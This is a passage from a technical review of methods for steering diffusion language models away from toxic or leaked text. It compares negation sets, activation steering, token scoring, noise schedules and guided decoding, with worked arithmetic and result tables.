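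The weight has a similar problem. At any given stage, it is higher for drafts that resemble the examples, as intended. But a fully masked draft is compatible with every example, so the estimate starts at its maximum of 1. The exact starting weight would be tiny, because the theorem assumes that unsafe texts are a small part of the training data. In the main LLaDA test, $\eta$ was 10, so the weight started at 10. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can't distinguish a draft close to the negation set from one "close to everything", and that developers have to retune $\eta$ for each model and negation set.

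With weights this large, plain subtraction fails. At $\beta=2$ the probability of *stupid* in the example would be $0.4+2(0.4-0.8)=-0.4$. The program therefore applies the correction to log-probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}\ \propto\ p_{\text{data}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

For $\beta=1/3$ this gives almost the same answer as the exact identity, and for $\beta=2$ it gives *stupid* a probability of 1.8%. But the formula also raises the model's own probabilities to the power $1+\beta$. If two words are equally likely under the unsafe prediction, the model's 60–40 preference between them becomes 69–31 at $\beta=1$ and 99–1 at $\beta=10$. This makes the model more predictable, much as a lower sampling temperature would, even where the negation set doesn't distinguish between the words.

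The theorem also assumes that the unsafe texts are part of the training data, but outsiders can't check this for LLaDA because its training data are not public. In addition, the theorem treats every text that is not on the list of unsafe examples as safe, so if the list contains 1,000 insults, any other insult counts as safe.

In their ICML abstract, Yusuf and colleagues describe steering toward "provably safe regions of the text space". In the discussion section, they write that the practical method is "not a safety certificate", and they give no bound on how far it strays from the exact method. The later statement is accurate, because the proof covers an ideal version that nobody can run.

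### What it did on toxic prompts

Yusuf and colleagues tested the method on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective had scored at 0.8 or above. They drew negation sets from RealToxicityPrompts itself, ToxiGen (toxic statements about groups of people) and BeaverTails (unsafe answers to instructions). The table gives the share of continuations that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

| Negation set | MDLM | LLaDA |
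|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |

Out of 1,000 such prompts, MDLM would produce 326 unsafe continuations instead of 384, and LLaDA 148 instead of 198. The method prevents about one unsafe output in seven for MDLM and one in four for LLaDA. It is worth using if its drawbacks are small, but a product that still fails on 15% of toxic prompts needs another safeguard. These prompts are among the worst in the collection, so the rates in normal use would be lower.

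The figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 prompts. At that size, a five-point drop is only about twice its standard error. A second run on different prompts found similar drops, from 37.8% to 31.2% and from 20.8% to 14.6%, so the effect is probably real. The differences between negation sets on MDLM amount to at most four prompts, too few by themselves to show that one set works better than another.

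The judge adds more uncertainty. If the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found for Llama Guard applied here, the true share of unsafe text would have fallen from 31% to 25% for MDLM and from 9% to 3% for LLaDA. The reduction in unsafe text for LLaDA might therefore be a quarter or nearly two-thirds, depending on how many texts the judge wrongly flagged. Yusuf and colleagues call for human labels to settle such questions.

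Guidance hardly changed MDLM's answers to harmless prompts. Their BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, rose from 0.554 to 0.555 with the best negation set but fell to 0.531 with ToxiGen.

About 500 to 1,000 examples were enough. With 100, MDLM's share of unsafe outputs fell by only 3.0 percentage points, and 5,000 helped less than 1,000. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that extra examples dilute the relevant ones. They didn't remove near-duplicates, so a carefully chosen set of the same size might do better.

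### The comparison with particle steering

A smaller test, on 100 prompts and MDLM, compared the method with selection among several drafts.

| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 42% | 49.0 | 15 minutes |
| Best of eight finished texts | 38% | 51.3 | 2 hours |
| Particle steering, four drafts | 39% | 43.5 | 4.4 hours |
| Particle steering, eight drafts | 32% | 42.6 | 8.7 hours |
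| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 33% | 34.6 | 18 minutes |

The Safety-Aware Denoiser matched eight-particle steering to within one prompt and took about 1/29 of the time. That ratio depends on the implementation. Four particles took almost 18 times as long as no guidance here, but only 3.4 times as long in Singhal and colleagues' image test. Still, generating eight drafts took two hours by itself, so eight-particle steering would have taken nearly seven times as long as the Safety-Aware Denoiser even if scoring had taken no time.

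The 38% unsafe rate for the best of eight drafts is surprisingly high. If each draft had an independent 42% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe for only about 1 in 1,000 prompts. Either the same prompts produced unsafe text nearly every time, or the score used to pick a draft didn't match Llama Guard's ratings. A better selection rule might have made both competing methods look much stronger.

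The lower perplexity is also hard to interpret, because the log-space formula alone makes text more predictable. The same effect could explain some of the drop in unsafe output, which would be consistent with the similar results from three quite different negation sets on MDLM. A run with harmless sentences in the negation set would show how much of the benefit comes from the examples.

### Keeping training text from leaking

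A negation set can also contain texts that a model must not reproduce, such as private records. Yusuf and colleagues fine-tuned MDLM on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 90% of a passage, and measured how closely its continuation matched the real ending. Guidance lowered the overlap from 18.6% to about 16%, with almost no change in BERTScore.

A harder test allowed an attacker 10,000 attempts to recover the hidden words exactly. With 10% of the words hidden at random, the share of passages the attacker could recover at least half the time fell from 62.2% to 11.0%. With 3% hidden, the share stayed at 100%. The comparison is approximate because the guided runs covered 200 passages and the unguided ones 500. The method seems to help when the model has to supply a good part of the text, but not when nearly all of it is visible.

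### Imitating a reference text

A negation set describes what to avoid. The opposite approach pulls the draft toward good examples. This looks unpromising for safety because nobody can list every acceptable answer, but *ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) avoids the problem by copying only the general character of a reference text, not its wording.

Inside the network, each position in a draft has a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. The activations in later layers reflect what a word means in context. ILRR changes them as follows:

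1. The program masks the reference text to the same degree as the current draft.
2. It runs the diffusion model on both texts in parallel.
3. At chosen layers, it averages the activations over small windows of neighbouring positions, six in the experiments.
4. It adds a multiple of the difference between the averages to the draft's activations, and the model goes on to predict the clean text.

In symbols, with $h_x$ for the draft's activations, $h_y$ for the reference's and $A$ for the averaging,

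$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \alpha\,\bigl(A(h_y)-A(h_x)\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, not the masking schedule. Suppose one activation averages 0.2 around a word in the draft and 0.8 in the same place in the reference. At $\alpha=0.7$, the program adds $0.7 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.42$ to it. If neighbouring words receive about the same addition, the differences between them remain, so the draft takes on the tone of the reference but keeps its own words. Avrahami and Nachmani found that the output shared few four-word sequences with the reference even at high strength.

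Their main toxicity experiment used the same 15 harmless prompts as the particle papers and also steered toward toxic text. On LLaDA, 71.2% of the 50-token continuations were toxic at the highest steering strength, compared with 9.0% for the best particle method, which had twice the computing budget. On MDLM, the figures were 15.9% and 3.8%. Changing the activations gives strong control, at least when steering toward toxic text.

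They also ran a test that matters more for safety, using the 791 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and a pool of only 20 safe reference texts that they wrote. For each prompt, the program chose the three most similar references and generated four 40-token continuations with each.

| Method on LLaDA | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Unguided | 40.9% |
| Best of two | 24.9% |
| Best of four | 13.2% |
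| ILRR, lower strength | 10.7% |
| ILRR, higher strength | 8.0% |

ILRR runs the model twice at each step, so it uses about as much compute as generating two drafts and keeping the better one, but it left only a third as many toxic continuations. This is a far larger effect than the Safety-Aware Denoiser's five points on the same LLaDA base model. However, the two tests differ in length, prompts and judge, and ILRR's judge was a toxicity classifier, which would not flag harmful advice that is politely worded. A model that imitates a calm text could also score well by changing the subject, as the steered GPT-2 models in Xu and colleagues' study tended to do.

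The results depend strongly on the quality of the reference. In a sentiment test on LLaDA, intact references gave 97% positive output. Replacing half of the words with full stops reduced this to 45%, and references that changed from positive to negative halfway gave 47%. A reference that kept repeating one idea still gave 84%, but the output became repetitive too. Avrahami and Nachmani used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the references, and they suggest scoring each one automatically before use. The operator therefore needs access to a good language model or a careful editor.

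A short reference can steer a longer text. The method stretches the reference's signal over the whole draft and varies its strength in waves, so it steers some parts strongly and others hardly at all. On 512-token texts from MDLM, references of about 60 tokens raised toxicity to 12.1%, compared with 3.0% for the best particle method. In one comparison, constant strength achieved 72% control, compared with 50% for varying strength, but perplexity was 142 instead of 82.

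### Scoring tokens in advance

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, do without extra model runs. Before generation, a program counts how often each token appears in texts labelled toxic and in texts labelled non-toxic. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the score of token $v$ for non-toxic writing is

$$s(v)=\frac{\log\text{odds}_{\text{non-toxic}}(v)-\log\text{odds}_{\text{toxic}}(v)}{\sqrt{1/c_{\text{non-toxic}}(v)+1/c_{\text{toxic}}(v)}},$$

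where $c$ is the number of times the token appears and the odds come from its frequency in each collection. The denominator shrinks the scores of rare tokens, whose frequencies are uncertain. During generation, the program limits each score to between −8 and 8, multiplies it by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the token's logit at every masked position.

Suppose that *stupid* appears 40 times in 100,000 tokens of toxic text and 10 times in 100,000 tokens of non-toxic text. Its score is then about −3.9. At $\lambda=0.7$, An and Han's setting for LLaDA, that score multiplies the word's odds by 0.064. If *late* has a score of zero, the probability of *stupid* falls from 40% to about 4%.

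If the operator collected ten times as much text with the same frequencies, the score for *stupid* would be −12.4. The program would limit it to −8, and the word would fall to about 0.2%, even though it would be no ruder than before. The score measures how certain the difference in frequency is, so common words with a slight skew can also get large scores. Adding data therefore also changes the strength of the steering.

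The same adjustment works on autoregressive models, but in a masked model it can also change the order in which tokens are filled in. LLaDA and Dream fill in their most confident predictions first, and the adjustment changes which ones those are. Favoured tokens tend to appear early, and the model then conditions the rest of the text on them.

The toxicity results are mixed. An and Han compared their method with a plain instruction in the prompt and with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. When the goal was non-toxic text, the results were:

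| Method | Classified as non-toxic | Mean Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 83.0% | 0.124 |
| Activation steering | 80.0% | 0.201 |
| DLM-SWAI | 92.5% | 0.146 |

With DLM-SWAI, 7.5% of texts were toxic, compared with 17% when the model was instructed to be polite, but the average toxicity score was higher. The results table doesn't include an unsteered model, and An and Han don't say which model it describes. The results don't settle whether steering with a table of token scores is safer than giving the instruction. At the chosen steering strengths, perplexity on these prompts was slightly lower than with the instruction on both LLaDA and Dream, so fluency did not suffer.

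The method works best when single words reveal the attribute. An and Han also steered texts toward three reading levels. The elementary level had 206 tokens with a score above 2, and human raters recognised 92% of the texts written for it. The intermediate level had four such tokens, and raters recognised 57% of its texts. Insults resemble the elementary level because single words reveal them. Harmful advice consists mostly of ordinary words, so it probably resembles the intermediate level.

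### What the operator has to supply

| Method | Material | Access to the model | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | A classifier, often trained on labelled noisy drafts | Drafts or token predictions | Classifier passes at each guided step |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 500 to 1,000 texts to avoid | Token predictions | About 20% |
| ILRR | One good reference text, or a small pool | Internal activations | About 100% |
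| DLM-SWAI | Two labelled collections, counted once | Token predictions | Almost none |

A negation set is the easiest of these to update because the operator can add examples of a new kind of abuse without collecting harmless texts for contrast. DLM-SWAI needs both kinds of text, and the counts must be redone for every model with a different tokenizer. ILRR needs the least text, but it requires access to the model's activations, which web services don't normally expose.

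Replacing the classifier doesn't remove its judgements, since a negation set drawn from the toxic end of RealToxicityPrompts contains text that Perspective scored as toxic. An and Han name no other toxicity collection, and they graded the results partly with Perspective, which is the kind of loop that Hartmann and colleagues warn about. Token scores may also worsen the bias against minorities. If *gay* is more common in comments labelled toxic, the score table lowers its probability in every sentence, whereas a classifier could take the context into account.

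Word combinations are also a problem. Yusuf and colleagues point out that their unsafe prediction treats each position separately and can't represent which words belong together. If the negation set contains *Open your sister's diary*, the program lowers the probability of *open* in the first position and *sister's* in the third, so the harmless *Return your sister's diary* becomes less likely too. DLM-SWAI has this weakness to a greater degree because its scores ignore both position and context. ILRR uses activations that depend on the surrounding words, so it has a better chance of recognising harmful advice, but Avrahami and Nachmani tested it on toxicity, sentiment and topic, not harmful advice. Adaptive steering with remasking, another method from 2026, addresses the problem more directly by taking its steering direction from pairs of harmful and safe answers.

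## Setting the strength and timing of guidance

Every steering method described so far has a strength setting, such as a guidance scale or a weight on the negation set. If the setting is too low, the model still produces insults, and if it is too high, the text deteriorates. Timing matters too, because a later denoising step can undo an earlier correction.

### What a stronger push costs

Suppose a model is choosing between three tokens. It gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier gives them non-toxic scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. At $\gamma=2$, guidance multiplies each probability by the square of its score:

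$$0.6\times0.2^2=0.024,\qquad 0.3\times0.8^2=0.192,\qquad 0.1\times0.9^2=0.081.$$

Dividing by the total, 0.297, gives new probabilities of 0.081, 0.646 and 0.273. The expected non-toxic score is $0.081\times0.2+0.646\times0.8+0.273\times0.9\approx0.78$, compared with 0.45 without guidance.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far guidance has moved the choice from the model's own preferences:

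$$D=\sum_v p_\gamma(v)\,\ln\frac{p_\gamma(v)}{p(v)}.$$

It is measured in nats and is zero when guidance changes nothing. At $\gamma=2$ the three terms are −0.162, 0.496 and 0.274, which add up to about 0.61. The table also gives the perplexity of the guided choice, with the unguided model as the reference.

| Guidance scale | New probabilities | Expected non-toxic score | Divergence (nats) | Perplexity |
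|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.53, 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.08, 0.65, 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.65, 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4.9 |

Increasing the guidance strength from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.21 and adds 0.23 nats of divergence from the unguided model. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the score by only 0.05 and adds 0.30 nats. The score can never exceed 0.9, and reaching that limit would require always choosing a token that has a 10% probability under the unguided model, which is a divergence of 2.30 nats.

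When the guidance scale $\gamma$ is small, the average log-score rises by about $\gamma V$ and the divergence by about $\gamma^2V/2$, where $V$ is the variance of the log-scores. Doubling a small scale therefore doubles the gain in average log-score but quadruples the divergence. For a single choice, no other way of changing the probabilities reaches the same average log-score with a smaller divergence.

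Noise in the classifier increases the divergence from the unguided model, because the classifier's scores differ slightly even between harmless words. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the log-score, they add about 0.02 nats per token at $\gamma=4$. Over 64 tokens that comes to 1.3 nats, more than the 0.91 nats due to the toxic word. At $\gamma=10$ the total is 8 nats. High guidance scales can therefore damage the whole text, including the harmless parts.

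Kim and Do measured the trade-off by steering the sentiment of text generated by a TESS-type model in 1,000 denoising steps. They multiplied the classifier's gradient by different strengths and used other classifiers to evaluate the output.

| Strength | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct word triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 17.0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 56.2% | 16.3 | 0.85 |
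| 200 | 74.1% | 19.4 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 90.1% | 26.8 | 0.85 |

Up to a strength of 20, control improved without an increase in perplexity. Gaining the last 16 points of accuracy meant raising perplexity by more than a third. At a strength of 20,000, perplexity reached 42.4 while the share of distinct triples rose to 0.90, so anyone who measured only diversity would have thought the text was improving.

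### Corrections that later steps undo

Guidance uses some of this strength to repeat corrections it has already made. In the TESS family, each denoising step adds fresh noise to every token and predicts them all again. If guidance has just replaced *stupid* with *late*, the next prediction may bring *stupid* back, because the model still gives it a higher probability. Kim and Do call this update-forgetting. In one of their runs, guidance toward positive sentiment produced *clean*, and later steps changed it to *dirty*.

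To measure the effect, they picked the five tokens with the largest classifier gradients at each step and checked whether those tokens changed at the next step. The classifier's confidence in the wanted sentiment fell by an average of 3 to 4% between consecutive guided updates, and often by more than 10% when at least three of the five tokens changed. Only 1 to 5% of the replacements were synonyms, so few of the changes were harmless rewording. Runs in which more tokens changed per step also ended with higher perplexity (correlation 0.86 after grouping the runs).

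A small calculation shows how much forgetting can matter. Suppose that at each step an insult becomes a polite word with probability $a$, and a polite word turns back into an insult with probability $b$. After many steps, the word is polite $a/(a+b)$ of the time. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$ that is 75%, and cutting $b$ to 0.03 raises it to 91%. Reaching 91% by raising $a$ instead would require guidance to correct every insult at every step, so protecting corrections can be as effective as using a much higher guidance scale.

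Samplers that re-mask tokens or replace them with random ones can lose the effect of earlier guidance in this way, but the basic masked sampler can't because it never changes a filled position.

### Different noise levels for different tokens

Kim and Do's remedy, TTA-Diffusion (for "token timestep allocation"), gives each token its own timestep. A token with a lower timestep receives less noise, so it changes less. Their adaptive rule sets the timestep of token $i$ from its gradient size $\hat g_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

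$$t_i=0.6\,t+0.4\,(1-\hat g_i)\,t.$$

At $t=100$, the token with the largest gradient gets a timestep of 60 and the one with the smallest keeps 100. A large gradient shows only that the classifier's score depends heavily on the word. The rule treats it as a sign that guidance has just moved the word in the right direction, but the score depends just as heavily on a slur that guidance has failed to remove, so the rule would protect the slur too.

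The detoxification test used a linear schedule instead of this rule. The schedule gives the first token no noise and the last token the most, so the text becomes fixed from left to right. The result therefore supports a more autoregressive order, not protecting the words that matter to the classifier.

For this test, Kim and Do took 203 prompts from the challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts and generated 20 continuations of up to 64 tokens for each. They call the scoring service the "Perplexity API", presumably meaning Perspective. All the models in the table have about 330 million parameters except LD4LG, which has 110 million and applies diffusion to a compressed representation of the text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

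| Method | Steps | Average toxicity | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts (autoregressive) | – | 15.1 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| LD4LG | 250 | 14.5 | – | 296.4 |
| TESS | 1,000 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 58.8 |
| TTA-Diffusion | 200 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 40.6 |
| TTA-Diffusion | 100 | 12.2 | 26.7 | 46.3 |
| TTA-Diffusion | 50 | 12.5 | 27.3 | 59.5 |

The paper's abstract labels these numbers differently. It reports a maximum toxicity of 12.2 against 14.5 and a perplexity of 26.0 against 32.0. In the results table, 12.2 and 14.5 are average toxicity, with LD4LG as the baseline, and 26.0 and 32.0 are maximum toxicity, with DExperts as the baseline. Kim and Do repeat the abstract's figures in the introduction and add that the advantage holds even with fewer than 100 steps. At 50 steps, toxicity is still low, but perplexity is worse than DExperts'.

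The schedule accounts for only part of the improvement. Kim and Do also retrained their model in stages to work with 50 steps instead of 5,000. Without the schedule, the retrained model had an average toxicity of 14.0 and a perplexity of 68.0 at 50 steps. The schedule lowered these to 12.5 and 59.5.

The adaptive rule itself had small effects in other tests. On sentiment at 100 steps, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.0% and lowered perplexity from 27.4 to 25.4. Adding it to Diffusion-LM raised accuracy from 72.8% to 75.6%. With Schiff and colleagues' classifier guidance for molecules, it increased the number of valid molecules from 721 to 756 at $\gamma=10$. Lowering $\gamma$ to 1 without the rule had a much larger effect, giving 989 valid molecules, but they scored lower on the desired property.

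### Learning a schedule for the scale

The scale can also change during a run. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, trained a small network to choose it for LLaDA with classifier-free guidance. At 30 points in each run, the network chooses one of 13 scales based on how far generation has progressed, how many tokens are still masked, how well the draft meets the goal, how confident the model is and which scale came before. Reinforcement learning rewards the network only for the finished text, based on both task success and low perplexity.

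After training, Zhou and Van de Cruys average the network's choices over many runs and apply the resulting schedule to every new prompt, so the final method doesn't adjust to individual drafts. The table shows success rates for 60 denoising steps, with perplexity in brackets.

| Schedule | All ten keywords included | Length target met | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
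| Best fixed scale | 71.4% (61) | 76.0% (302) | 99.0% (185) | 32.8% (137) |
| Rising in a straight line | 73.8% (62) | 85.4% (375) | 98.6% (346) | 38.0% (301) |
| Falling in a straight line | 66.2% (89) | 65.6% (397) | 98.4% (165) | 27.0% (99) |
| Learned | 74.6% (56) | 92.8% (206) | 99.4% (145) | 40.2% (110) |

The learned schedule beats the best fixed scale on both measures in every column. Some of the perplexity gain is unsurprising, since training rewarded low perplexity under GPT-2, the same model used in the evaluation. The 17-point gain on length is harder to explain this way.

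The learned guidance scale rises in the first half of the run and then falls for keywords and length, but starts high and declines for sentiment. Toxicity is also a matter of tone, so the sentiment schedule is probably the better guess for detoxification. But a declining shape isn't enough by itself, because the learned schedule for turning negative sentences positive also declines, yet a linear decrease did worst on that task. Zhou and Van de Cruys didn't test toxicity, harmful advice or hostile prompts, and a developer would need to train a new schedule for each.

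### Choosing which tokens become final

In masked diffusion, a developer can leave the model's predictions alone and change the order in which they become permanent. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, tested this on LLaDA and Dream. At each step, their program fills every mask with the model's best guess and has a classifier score the resulting text. It then deletes one guessed token at a time and scores the text again. The drop in score shows how much that token contributes to the goal. The program makes permanent the token with the highest value of

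$$r_i=\lambda\,q_i+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the model's confidence and $\Delta_i$ is the token's contribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.75$, a token with confidence 0.9 and contribution 0.2 gets 0.725. Another with confidence 0.7 and contribution 1 gets 0.775 and goes first. The model then has to fit the remaining words around it.

In the main test, LLaDA continued 300 product reviews with 60 tokens each, and the goal was negative sentiment.

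| Order | Negative-sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only ($\lambda=1$) | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 0.53 | 10.5 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.63 | 10.6 |
| Contribution only ($\lambda=0$) | 0.70 | 12.5 |
| Random | 0.41 | 13.1 |

Changing the order nearly doubled the score at $\lambda=0.5$ and raised perplexity by about one point, with no extra denoising steps (every run used 60). A random order did not give the same gain, so the improvement depends on which order is used. On Dream, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The classifier used for guidance also produced these scores, but the settings ranked the same when a different classifier scored the texts.

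Aigueperse and colleagues also varied how many tokens become permanent at once, from one to three. The number rises with the draft's score, the model's confidence, or a mixture of the two. Using the score alone gave 0.51 for negative sentiment at a perplexity of 18.7, and using confidence alone gave 0.33 at 12.5. Changing the order controlled the text better and damaged it less, but took more steps.

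They tested sentiment, subjectivity, whether a summary followed from a dialogue and whether a caption matched an image, but no safety goals. In detoxification, deleting *stupid* from *The cook was stupid.* makes the sentence less toxic, so the word has a low contribution and tends to become permanent later than the others. This delay gives the model more chances to change its prediction. But the program must eventually fill every position, so it will keep *stupid* if the model still predicts it at the end.

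### A tuning procedure

Since no single scale or schedule suits every task, a developer has to tune both for each combination of model, classifier and goal. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the sampler, the text length and the number of tokens per step at the values users will get.
2. Collect prompts that often lead to toxic text, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that mention minorities or use a dialect.
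3. Set a fluency budget before seeing any results. For example, perplexity may rise by at most 20% on each group of harmless prompts, and the share of distinct word triples may fall by at most 0.02.
4. Try strengths a factor of ten apart, then smaller intervals around the promising ones. Combine each strength with several time windows, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole run.
5. Plot the judging classifier's score against perplexity, and then against diversity. Discard every setting that another one beats on all three.
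6. Among the settings within the budget, choose the one with the least toxicity. Test it on new prompts and have people read a sample.

The choice of guidance strength can depend on how much increase in perplexity the budget allows. In Kim and Do's sentiment sweep, unguided text had a perplexity of 17.0. With a 20% budget, perplexity could rise to 20.4, and a developer would choose a strength of 200, which gave 74.1% accuracy. With a 60% budget, it could rise to 27.2, and the developer would choose 2,000, which gave 90.1%. A developer who sets the budget after seeing these results can justify either strength.

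New prompts are necessary because the setting that scores best in a large sweep may do so partly by luck. With 500 continuations and a true toxicity rate of 4%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If 20 settings all had that true rate, the lowest measured rate among them would be about 2.4%.

The timing of guidance can matter as much as its strength, because drafts tend to settle before the run ends, as SSD-LM's sample did. In a 200-step sample published by Kim and Do, the text is recognisably a negative restaurant review by step 80, and its words don't change over the last 40 steps. In their tests on longer texts, they stopped guidance halfway through the run to keep the output varied.

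Stopping guidance early is riskier in a basic masked model. If guidance covers only the first quarter of the steps, as in the main tests of the Safety-Aware Denoiser, the model fills in about three quarters of the tokens without it. The method then relies on the early words to influence the rest, which may prevent text that is hostile throughout but won't stop a single slur that appears near the end.

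### Signs of too much guidance

Repetition is the easiest sign to spot. Zhou and Van de Cruys asked LLaDA for a sentence with ten keywords. With a fixed scale and 30 steps, it wrote of "a hidden hole hole that threatened to wounded men men". With 60 steps, the fixed scale produced a readable sentence. When a step fills several positions, guidance raises the probability of a favoured word at each one, and because the positions are sampled independently, the word can be picked more than once. A developer who sees repetition should therefore try more steps as well as a lower scale.

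Text that drifts off topic is harder to detect because it can be fluent and harmless. One of Kim and Do's prompts breaks off at the start of an obscene football chant, and the guided model mostly avoids the prompt by continuing with a report on England's fixtures. Another prompt ends with "George, you heartless", and the model stays with it by adding "man who just stole my heart." Perplexity and toxicity scores may not distinguish these two continuations, so the developer needs a measure of relevance or a human reader.

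The last sign is that the guiding classifier's score keeps rising while the judge's score stalls. Beyond that point, more strength mostly exploits the guiding classifier's mistakes. In Singhal and colleagues' particle experiments, for example, scoring 16 predicted texts per draft instead of four raised the share of texts with the target attribute by 11 percentage points according to the guiding classifier, but by only 3 according to the judge.

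### What each step costs

Computing time also limits these choices. The table roughly estimates the time for one guided step, counting an unguided step of the diffusion model as 1 and one classifier pass as $c$. The estimates assume that computing time is proportional to model size and that computing a gradient takes about as long as the forward pass before it. The last two columns are for an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model.

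| Method | Work per step | Toxicity classifier, 0.1 billion parameters | Guard model, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gradient, three updates | $1+6c$ | 1.08 | 7 |
| One gradient passed back through the diffusion model too | $2+2c$ | 2.03 | 4 |
| Classifier-free guidance (no classifier) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eight particles, four predicted texts each | $8+32c$ | 8.4 | 40 |
| Token order by contribution, 60-token text | $1+31.5c$ on average | 1.39 | 32.5 |

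Gradients from a small toxicity classifier take almost no extra compute. Detecting harmful advice may require a guard model, which makes every method that uses a classifier compute-intensive. Scoring drafts only at every tenth step reduces the relative compute of particle steering with a guard model from 40 to about 11. Restricting guidance to a quarter of the steps likewise reduces the average relative compute of classifier-free guidance from 2 to 1.25.

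Measured times are somewhat higher than the count suggests. Aigueperse and colleagues found that ordering tokens by contribution took 49% more time with a small sentiment classifier, much of it spent decoding text and preparing the shortened versions. Committing a variable number of tokens needs only one classifier call per step and added 8.5%. They also compared ordering by contribution with generating more texts and keeping the best, using equal compute. At $\lambda=0.75$, ordering was slightly better on LLaDA (a sentiment score of 0.53 versus 0.48) and about the same on Dream.

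On Kim and Do's much smaller diffusion model, guidance made each step about 43% slower, but the number of steps affected the total time more. With 50 steps, their guided model, TTA-Diffusion, took 2.0 times as long as GPT-2, and with 200 it took 7.9 times as long. DExperts took 2.6 times as long as GPT-2, so TTA-Diffusion was faster only with 50 steps, when its text was less fluent.

The same arithmetic applies to masked models that fill in many tokens at once. Filling in one token per step instead of eight takes eight times as many passes through the diffusion model, as does running eight particles at eight tokens per step. With a small classifier, the two options take about the same compute, so a developer should compare them directly.

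## Comparing guidance with guided decoding in autoregressive models

Guiding a diffusion model is a safety advantage only if it works better than what developers can already do with an autoregressive model. Guided decoding, which steers a frozen autoregressive model as it generates text, predates Diffusion-LM, and most versions use the same formula.

### Bayes' rule, one token at a time

If $a$ is the wanted attribute, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token as

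$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)\ \propto\ p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;p(a\mid x_{\le i}).$$

As before, the language model supplies the first factor and a classifier the second, which is now the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text so far and the candidate token. Over a whole text, the classifier's terms cancel in pairs:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,\frac{p(a\mid x_{\le i})}{p(a\mid x_{<i})}=\frac{p(x)\,p(a\mid x)}{p(a)}=p(x\mid a).$$

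With a perfect classifier and a scale of 1, guided decoding therefore samples from exactly the distribution that diffusion guidance is meant to sample from. At other scales the terms no longer cancel, and neither approach is exact.

In the earlier example where only *xx* is toxic, guided decoding starts with *x* a third of the time and never adds a second *x*. It therefore produces no toxic text and keeps the three harmless texts equally likely. Masked diffusion did this only when it revealed one token at a time.

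How well a classifier can judge an unfinished text is an open question. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) addresses it by training the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, with each prefix given the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict how a text will turn out rather than to describe the words so far.

Suppose a model continues *The cook was* with *as* 30% of the time and *late* 70% of the time, and that 80% of the sentences starting *The cook was as* end in an insult, such as *as thick as a plank*. A classifier for finished texts might score this prefix 0.95, the same as *late*, because it contains nothing rude yet. The probability of *as* would then stay at 30%. If clean endings score 0.95 and insults 0.2, the correct score for the prefix is the average over its endings, $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.2=0.35$, which lowers the probability of *as* to about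 14%.

Yang and Klein's hardest test was to complete rhyming couplets by Shakespeare. The second line had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21% and PPLM 0%. In one couplet, FUDGE wrote *pretty* after the seventh syllable, which left room for *clear* to fall on the tenth and rhyme with *fear*. A left-to-right model can thus plan ahead if its classifier has learned to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will meet the constraints. Training the classifiers on 10 million texts from GPT-2 itself helped, because the right score for a prefix depends on how that model would continue it.

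### Where the scores come from

Running a classifier on each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens for every word generated would take far too long, so FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable. CAIF, the method in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022), scores 100 and uses an off-the-shelf classifier without retraining it on prefixes. Sitdikov and colleagues also found that CAIF can skip the classifier with little loss when the language model is fairly sure of the next token, which is about half the time.

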